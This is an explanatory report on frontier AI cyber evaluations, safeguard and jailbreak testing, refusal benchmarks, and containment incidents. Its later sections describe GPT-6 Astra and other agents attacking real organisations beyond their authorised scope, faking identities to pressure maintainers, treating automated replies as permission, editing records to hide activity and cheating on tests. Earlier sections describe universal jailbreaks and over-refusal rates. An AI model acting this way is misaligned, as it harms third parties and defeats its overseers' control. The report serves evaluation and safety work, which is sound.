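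### Puzzles with a hidden answer

The simplest cyber tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, which come from hacking competitions. The target contains a secret piece of text, the flag, that the model should be able to reach only by exploiting a weakness. Scoring is automatic because the model either submits the right text or doesn't, and testers average the results over several attempts.

UK AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as breaking weak encryption, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation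 of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

At the end of April 2026, the institute reported scores on its expert tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Earlier that month it had published a score about four points higher for Mythos Preview, so the three-point gap between the two models means little. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

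These puzzles leave out most of what makes a real attack difficult. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised them for lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of the monitoring that defenders do. Anyone solving a puzzle also knows that there is a weakness to find and that they can exploit it in a reasonable time, whereas an attacker studying a real product may spend a month on it and find nothing.

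The puzzles are also too easy for the best models, and OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag test along with another test it used for the High threshold.

In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the flag by a shortcut gets the same score as one that solves the puzzle, so testers have to read the records of successful runs as well as count the successes.

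### Flaws in real software

More realistic tests use software that people actually run. Some of them start from a publicly known flaw and measure whether the model can exploit it. ExploitBench uses 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and there are 16 milestones, from triggering the flaw to running its own code on the target. The score for a flaw is the share of milestones the model reached across the five attempts, or 100% if any attempt reached the final one.

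Scoring a model by its best result across several attempts makes sense in security because an attacker can often try again, but it hides how reliable the model is. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83).

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected that this was partly memory, since the flaws were old enough for accounts of them to be in the training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version, described in its *Path to Astra*, from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws, known as zero-days.

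ExploitGym, which contains 869 known flaws, has stricter scoring. It gives no credit for partial progress. The model must run its own code on the target, and a second AI model checks that the first used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

Tests of whether a model can find flaws are harder to grade. When a program crashes, the grader has to establish that the flaw in question caused the crash. OpenAI found that the public grader for one such test, SEC-bench Pro, often couldn't do this, which limited the score any model could get. OpenAI wrote a replacement grader and told the test's maintainer.

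The most realistic tests give the model a current product and a goal, with no planted flaw and no guarantee that the product has one. Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 such challenges on real software and hardware. OpenAI summarised the results in Astra's system card, and the totals match those in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which also breaks them down by difficulty.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
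|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench, long attacks with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

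Irregular labelled the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, and the labels turned out to be rough. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The overall improvement is large enough that this hardly matters, but it would be unwise to conclude much from a model reaching a particular level.

The evasion score barely changed. If that result holds in other tests, Astra is much better than its predecessor at breaking into computer systems but no better at avoiding detection, which would be good news for organisations that monitor their networks.

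#### Where Irregular and OpenAI differ

In Irregular's tests, Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place. In the browser case that Irregular describes, the test ran with the browser's sandbox switched off, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

OpenAI reported more success in its own tests. Its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours Astra had broken out of the browser's sandbox, although the experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

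This difference matters because OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability refers to hardened targets. Judging by Irregular's results alone, Astra might have fallen short of that level.

Both sets of results could be correct, because the tests differed. OpenAI ran Astra at its highest effort setting with web access, the target's source code and up to 64 copies working under a lead agent. Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The targets were also different, and the two organisations may not mean the same thing by "hardened".

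Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's result because the company responsibly withheld the names of the products while their makers fixed the flaws. The rating brought extra restrictions on OpenAI's own product, which makes exaggeration less likely, though a company may also benefit when customers hear that its model is powerful. An outside tester could settle the matter by repeating the experiment with the same computing budget.

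### Simulated networks and "The Last Ones"

An attacker who can exploit a single flaw still has to turn it into control of a whole organisation's systems. Cyber ranges test whether a model can do this by giving it a simulated network and a goal that takes many steps to reach. Testers count how many steps the model completes and how often it reaches the goal.

UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company with four subnetworks and about 20 computers, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

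In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. In the other seven, it averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The fact that Mythos Preview sometimes finished is a more important difference between the two models than the moderate gap in their averages.

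UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which the institute received later, finished in six of ten attempts. A small improvement in reliability could produce that much change. If a model got one try at each of the 32 steps and the steps were independent, it would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60% of the time. In real attacks, a model can retry a step or get permanently stuck on one, but occasional mistakes similarly reduce the chance of finishing any long task.

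According to the same report, GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten attempts, although the institute had first announced two. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

UK AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial equipment. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed because it got stuck on ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial part, so the result does not measure its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished the range in three of ten attempts.

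Both ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network in some important ways. The model starts with access to the network. Nobody monitors the network, which has little security software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

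#### Models that anyone can download

Ranges also help to show how quickly these abilities spread to open-weight (downloadable) models. UK AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The gap is wider on "The Last Ones" than on short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well there as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Open-weight models therefore seem to catch up on individual skills before they can combine them in sequence.

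In July 2026, UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment with the American testing centre, then still called CAISI, of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. American officials had told the centre the month before to pause its own reports, and this is one of its few recent public cyber findings.

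### A range with stronger defences

Once several models could finish "The Last Ones", UK AISI needed a harder test. It built "Zero Energy" with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The fictional company does sensitive research and has separate corporate, management and research sections. It encrypts or signs its internal traffic, reserves a computer for administrators and runs software that detects attacks on individual machines. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers did not plant a way in.

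The models had no login details and were told only to gain administrative control of the research section. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it could complete, and an infrastructure fault cut another short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per run, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which was presumably its fastest run. Even $429 is a trivial sum for a criminal group, and much less than a skilled person would charge for a week's work.

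How the models succeeded may matter more than how fast they did it. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. In "The Last Ones" a model could succeed by finding weaknesses the designers had planted, while in "Zero Energy" it had to discover a route the designers didn't know about.

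The test had several gaps. The network had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. The software lacked the latest updates, and UK AISI had turned off a Windows protection that did not work well on the simulated machines. A mistake in setting up the router also let the models reach internal systems from the start, so they did not have to break in from outside. UK AISI plans to correct this and run separate tests that start outside and inside the network.

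UK AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. That is reasonable as a statement about the models' skill, but the models might do worse against a real company, whose staff may notice the attack and stop it. The institute hasn't yet published a test against an active security team, which is probably the biggest gap in the evidence on what these models could do.

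Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, interpreted the results similarly. He said they did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies by themselves. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027.

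"Zero Energy" is also relevant to the disagreement between OpenAI and Irregular. One way for a model to meet OpenAI's Critical definition is to devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. Both Astra models did something very similar in the institute's test. This result is the best outside support so far for OpenAI's rating, although the missing defences and the router mistake leave room for doubt.

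### How long a task a model can finish

A 32-step range shows how two models compare on one network, but it is awkward for tracking progress over several years because early models barely start it and later ones finish it. UK AISI instead tracks progress with a time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it.

The institute measures the length of each of its narrow tasks by how long an expert would take to complete it, regardless of how long the model takes. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Models generally fail more often as tasks get longer, so the institute can estimate the length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes, which means the model would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided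 they resemble the tasks in the test.

An 80% success standard is stricter than the 50% standard METR popularized, and gives a shorter time horizon. The more relevant standard depends on the attack. An attacker who can quietly try again may be content with 50%, since three independent attempts have an 87.5% chance of at least one success, but one whose first failure would alert the defenders needs a more reliable model.

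In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every eight months, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. If a model has a 16-minute horizon, its successor a year later would have a horizon of about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

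Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, so well that the institute couldn't measure them properly. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. If a model hardly ever fails, testers can't find the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, so the estimate depends on what they assume about longer tasks that nobody has tried. The institute said it was unclear whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

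The institute can calculate a time horizon only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on its cyber ranges. Without the limit, the best models succeed too often for the calculation to work. Using the same limit for every model makes old and new ones comparable, but it understates what an attacker who could pay for more tokens would get from the new ones. The time horizon is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what they can do now.

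The rate looks fairly reliable. Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024. These groups used different tasks and success rates, and all found that the horizon doubles at least every six months. However, none of their measures involves a target that actively defends itself.

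### What a model does without being asked

In all the tests so far, the model is told to attack something. In September 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets that its instructions did not include.

The institute gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulated environment. The simulation appeared to include the wider internet, with open-source projects and their maintainers, but other AI models produced all the responses and Astra could not reach any real system. The cyber classifiers were off.

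Astra carried out a supply-chain attack from start to finish in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that other people rely on in order to reach them through it. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the scope of the test. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that were correct.

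The rate of completed unrequested attacks depends on conduct as well as ability, because it is the chance that a model attempts an attack multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. If both models attempted attacks in 40% of runs, Astra would reach 29.2% if 73% of its attempts worked, and Sol would reach 6.3% if about 16% of its attempts did. The two would then be equally likely to attempt an attack and differ only in skill. GPT-5.5's perfect record might similarly reflect a lack of skill.

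The institute's other findings suggest that skill isn't the whole explanation, because Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models. A tester could separate skill from willingness to attack without permission by also running the same challenges with the outside targets explicitly allowed and measuring how often each model succeeds.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference in the same institute's earlier tests, reported in OpenAI's system card of 3 September. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled it out more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute was still running follow-up experiments at the time, which may be why its later figure of 29.2% is so much higher. The earlier and later figures should not be read as repeated measurements of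 the same thing.

Clear instructions evidently help a great deal. But at a rate of 2 violations in 500 runs, a company that gave agents thousands of equally difficult security tasks should still expect some violations.

Astra tried to request permission in 81% of the runs that OpenAI's card describes, while its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, never did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer could fix part of this problem by making an unanswered request count as a refusal.

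The main doubt about the test is whether Astra believed the environment was real. The model often considered in its chain of thought that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew that no real people were involved, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. However, a model's belief that its environment is simulated offers little protection against real attacks. Models from other companies have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, and in one of UK AISI's own tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

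OpenAI's own tests of the same model were more favourable. The company reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the less favourable independent findings, although the system card included them. Socket has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against supply-chain attacks, but people who read only the announcement would have got a one-sided impression.

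The two results are compatible if a model's behavior depends on the kind of task. A model has little reason to break rules in most coding jobs, because it can finish them without doing so. UK AISI, drawing partly on earlier incidents, chose hard challenges in which attacking someone else's software might look like the only way to succeed. Astra could break rules less often than Sol in everyday work but more often when it is stuck. OpenAI's figure would be more useful to a company that wants help with office software, and UK AISI's to one that plans to leave an agent alone with a difficult security problem.

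## Testing whether the safeguards hold

A developer can justify releasing a weak model by claiming that it cannot help an attacker much. To release a model that does well on dangerous tasks, the developer has to claim instead that its safeguards will stop users from getting enough help to cause severe harm. OpenAI had to make this second claim for GPT-5.6, which it treated as High in both biology and cyber.

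Safeguards are harder to test than a model's abilities, which are much the same whoever uses it. A safeguard that stops a thousand people may fail against one who is more skilled or more patient.

OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, probably exist for every model, and it tries to make them slow and expensive to find. It worries less about one dangerous answer getting through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help. For cyber misuse, it estimates dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each of 100 exchanges had an independent 95% chance of getting past the safeguards, all 100 would succeed only 0.6% of the time (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). A real attacker can retry after a failure, so the protection is weaker than this suggests. A universal jailbreak would remove most of it, which is why testers put so much effort into finding one.

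### The layers of protection

The innermost layer is the model's own training to refuse, which OpenAI measures with the other safeguards off. On severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (95.8%). But GPT-5.6 Sol avoided refusing 98.9% of harmless requests about advanced biology, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5.

Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. On GPT-5.6, a fast classifier picks out messages about biology or cyber security and passes only those to a slower model, which would be expensive to run on everything. The slower model compares the messages with OpenAI's policy and can block the answer. Sol and Terra, a smaller model in the same family, also have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations as it writes and can pause the answer while another check runs.

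OpenAI trains the refusals and the filters separately so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests. Its figures for the filters' recall show how much these shared failures matter. Recall here is the share of harmful examples that the filters caught in a deliberately difficult test set.

| | Checking requests | Checking answers | Both together | Both, if their misses were independent |
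|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cyber | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column is calculated from the first two and assumes that OpenAI used the same examples throughout. In cyber, checking requests as well as answers added less than one percentage point. The two checks apparently missed mostly the same examples, so the number of layers is a poor measure of how well a set of safeguards works.

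OpenAI monitors accounts for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as repeated attempts to get help with a dangerous procedure, and can restrict or ban an account. It also made GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can label requests by user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company.

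The remaining layer is restricted access. OpenAI lets vetted biology organisations and security professionals use abilities that it blocks for the public, though it still monitors them and blocks their most dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) lists several weaknesses of such schemes in biology, including shared login details, false credentials and the difficulty of verifying users' identities and intentions. There seems to be no published test in which outsiders tried to get into one of these programmes under false pretences.

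These layers offer little protection once anyone can download a model, so its developer may instead remove dangerous material from the training data. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for protein models, but that further training could undo it.

### Requests a model should refuse or answer

The simplest outside test is a fixed list of requests. SecureBio's BioTIER has 542 requests, written by 15 specialists with PhDs. A model serving the general public should refuse 398 of them, of which 249 concern the most catastrophic risks and 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. It should answer the other 144, which range from ordinary biology to harmless questions about alarming subjects.

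SecureBio sends each request to a model ten times. If the developer's filter blocks the request, that counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three other AI models vote on whether the response contains what the user asked for. A partial answer with a warning counts as an answer, while general background counts as a refusal.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol after the model's limited release in June 2026 and reported that it refused 66% of the high-risk requests and answered 99% of the safe ones. Marshall and colleagues had tested 52 other models, some twice.

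| Model | Risky requests refused | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% in May, 95.0% in July | 86–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% in May, 52.3% in July | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% in May, 73.5% in July | 98–100% |
| gpt-oss 120B (downloadable) | 47.1% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (downloadable) | 5.6% | 98–100% |

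The scores of three of the four models that SecureBio retested changed by 12 points or more within weeks, so a score should be reported with the test date as well as the model name. Eight of Anthropic's Claude models refused more than 90% of the risky requests, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%.

#### Two kinds of error

A model can fail by answering risky requests or by refusing safe ones. If the 66% refusal rate covers all 398 risky requests, as BioTIER's standard score does, GPT-5.6 Sol answered about 135 of them. It wrongly refused only one or two of the 144 safe requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered fewer risky requests, about 14, but refused more safe ones, about 34.

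Almost everyone who asks about biology has a good reason, so even a low rate of wrongful refusals blocks many legitimate questions. Suppose one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million questions, 100 would be dangerous. A model that answers 99% of the safe ones would wrongly refuse about 10,000, and a model that answers 76% would wrongly refuse about 240,000. These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary users, because many of BioTIER's safe requests are deliberately borderline, and the cautious Claude models tended to refuse those.

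The problem may be worse in longer research tasks. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 61 routine tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones.

Ranking models by refusals alone would put a model that refuses everything at the top. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 47 groups of three prompts. The prompts in each group share the same task framing but differ in biological risk, so a model has to judge the risk to treat them correctly.

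#### What 66% leaves open

The 66% could describe quite different models. A model that refused all 249 catastrophic requests and answered all 149 about research, a policy some people would consider reasonable, would score 62.6%. Another model with the same score might answer a third of the catastrophic requests. GPT-5.6 Sol probably answered at least some catastrophic requests, because Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every request on one catastrophic subject, which they do not name. Even the four most cautious Claude models answered most of the requests on that subject.

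The average also doesn't show how consistent the refusals are. A model might refuse the same two-thirds of requests every time, or it might refuse each request 66% of the time. In the second case, someone who asked five times would have about an 87% chance of getting an answer.

BioTIER tests how models respond to direct questions in English. It doesn't include jailbreaks or long conversations, and it doesn't check whether the answers are correct. GPT-5.6 Sol answers a third of the questions, and getting those responses takes no special skill, though they may be wrong. A high score is weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker, since a model that refuses 95% of direct questions might still answer after one good jailbreak.

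An attacker can also use a different model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky requests. It is less capable than the best closed models, so its answers may be less useful. But one company's refusals protect the public less when a comparable model answers freely.

BioTIER is starting to appear in other developers' reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam a refusal score of 64.6% and ranks it second of 13 models. That rank depends on which models were compared, since eight Claude models had already scored above 90% in SecureBio's tests.

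### How long an expert needs to get through

Testers measure how well safeguards hold up against skilled attackers by timing how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI said it had found weaknesses in every system it tested, but that the effort required rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, described the increase as from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

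The protection was much stronger against some kinds of harm than others. On one model, the institute's experts needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the improvement to developers' work on safeguards.

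The institute does not seem to have published a newer, directly comparable figure. Its 2026 results on cyber safeguards are less encouraging. According to OpenAI, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent tasks. The institute then found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. These appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, which matters because a jailbreak that makes a model much less competent is of little use to an attacker.

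The number of hours experts take to break a model's safeguards is easy to misread. UK AISI's testers could see how OpenAI's filters classified each attempt and read the safety model's reasoning, so an outsider would probably take longer. But seven hours is only one working day, and a jailbreak that took an expert that long to find might take the next person a few minutes to copy. Experts also learn from earlier models, so if they break a new one faster, its safeguards may be weaker or the experts may have improved.

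Automation makes staff hours an even less reliable measure of how well safeguards hold. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers who use such tools should report the computing cost as well as the staff time.

OpenAI recommends that reports on safeguards state which attacker the test represents and how much effort the testers were allowed. Allowing too little effort makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, while allowing far more than any likely attacker could manage makes the danger look greater than it is.

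#### Public bounties

A developer can also offer a reward to anyone who finds a jailbreak. F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), a newsletter, reported that OpenAI announced a public bounty for universal jailbreaks on 23 April, the day it published GPT-5.5's system card.

A bounty attracts people the developer would not have thought to hire, and it pays for results instead of time. A successful claim proves that a weakness exists, but an unclaimed reward is harder to interpret, because skilled people may not have tried, the prize may have been too small, or someone may have found a jailbreak and chosen to keep or sell it. An unclaimed bounty would be useful evidence only if the developer published how many people took part, roughly how long they spent, what access they had and what counted as a success.

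### What the British and American institutes found at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the most detailed public account of outsiders testing biological safeguards. UK AISI began looking for universal jailbreaks in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models and prototypes of its safeguards, and turned off account bans so that the testers could keep working.

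UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, including settings that had let harmful material in or out without any filter checking it. It responded to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further. OpenAI also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring.

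UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. At the end of testing, it could still find universal jailbreaks, but only by using sophisticated methods and triggering many warnings. An ordinary user who triggered that many would probably lose their account before finishing. Account monitoring was therefore an important part of the protection, and someone who could keep opening new accounts would weaken it. These findings were published by OpenAI, which reported the institute's view and acknowledged that jailbreaks were still possible.

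The American centre's published findings from the same period concern a different kind of safeguard. It found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The centre's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI credits both institutes with improvements but has not described any specific biology finding from the American centre.

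OpenAI has also begun preparing for models that could help experts create new biological threats. It developed six harmless stand-in tasks and asked red-teamers to attempt them. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. OpenAI keeps the underlying scenarios secret but has shown them to a few outside organisations.

The GPT-5.6 system card describes UK AISI's safeguard results only for cyber, so the lack of a reported biological jailbreak is not a sign that the biological safeguards held.

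### Why a fix needs a new test

When testers report a jailbreak, the developer reproduces it and then changes the model, the filters or the product settings. The testers retry the jailbreak, then try variations on it. They then search for new ones, because a fix may block one method without removing the underlying weakness.

GPT-5.6 shows that blocking one jailbreak does not make a model's safeguards secure against others. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak that left the model's abilities almost intact. With the safeguards off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks using the jailbreak, compared with its normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after further fixes. UK AISI still found other universal jailbreaks in every round. A score of zero against a known attack shows only that the safeguards stop that attack,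 which the developer has had every chance to prepare for.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested the jailbreaks from earlier models and started a new round of attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a developer's tests tend to favour its newest model if the developer has used similar attacks in training.

Fixes can also make safeguards too strict. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but acknowledged that they got in the way of legitimate users. Testers therefore need to repeat the harmless requests along with the attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on BioTIER without becoming overcautious, as its refusals of risky requests rose by 28 points while its answers to safe ones hardly changed.

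A fix for one model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI has to train its activation classifiers separately for each model because internal patterns differ between models.

There may be no time for another round of testing before launch. By the day of GPT-5.6's general release, OpenAI had worked on all the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but the institute still expected to find similar ones. A developer's claim to have fixed every reported jailbreak is more convincing if outsiders attacked the final version afterwards, and the longer they spent on it, the better.

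## Keeping tests from reaching real systems

Cyber tests are hazardous because the agent has tools, its safeguards are off and it has been told to break into a target. If the test network has a route to the internet, the agent can attack a real company with the same commands it uses on the practice target.

In July 2026, UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that agents had acted against real organisations during tests. A commentary in SC Media argued against treating these failures as the same, because they were technically different. UK AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. The security firm Irregular had left a connection open by mistake, which affected several developers. At OpenAI, agents broke out of a closed environment.

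### Internet access on purpose

UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

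Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. The runs were not independent of each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI says Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

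In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that several cases had only narrowly avoided it, because they had depended on people being careful.

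The agents were trying to solve the range. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. That may have pushed agents towards outside targets, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

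The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products. That explanation doesn't fit UK AISI well, because the institute sells no models and had to admit several mistakes of its own.

### Internet access by mistake

In Irregular's test, the model had to help a malicious employee at a fictional medium-sized company steal data from the company's production database without anyone noticing. The model's instructions gave the company's name and the target's addresses inside the simulated network.

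The name also belonged to a real website. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm's designers usually check for this, but the site was little known and they missed it. The environment could also reach the internet, although OpenAI says its models had been told it could not. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site. It had weak security, and Irregular thinks most leading models could easily have exploited it.

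The instruction about internet access may have made things worse, because an agent told it has no access could reasonably treat any website it can reach as part of the exercise.

Models being tested for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). The Blaze is a conservative American news site, but its account of Anthropic's figures is detailed and agrees with other reports. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cyber test runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, and in each incident its models compromised a different organisation.

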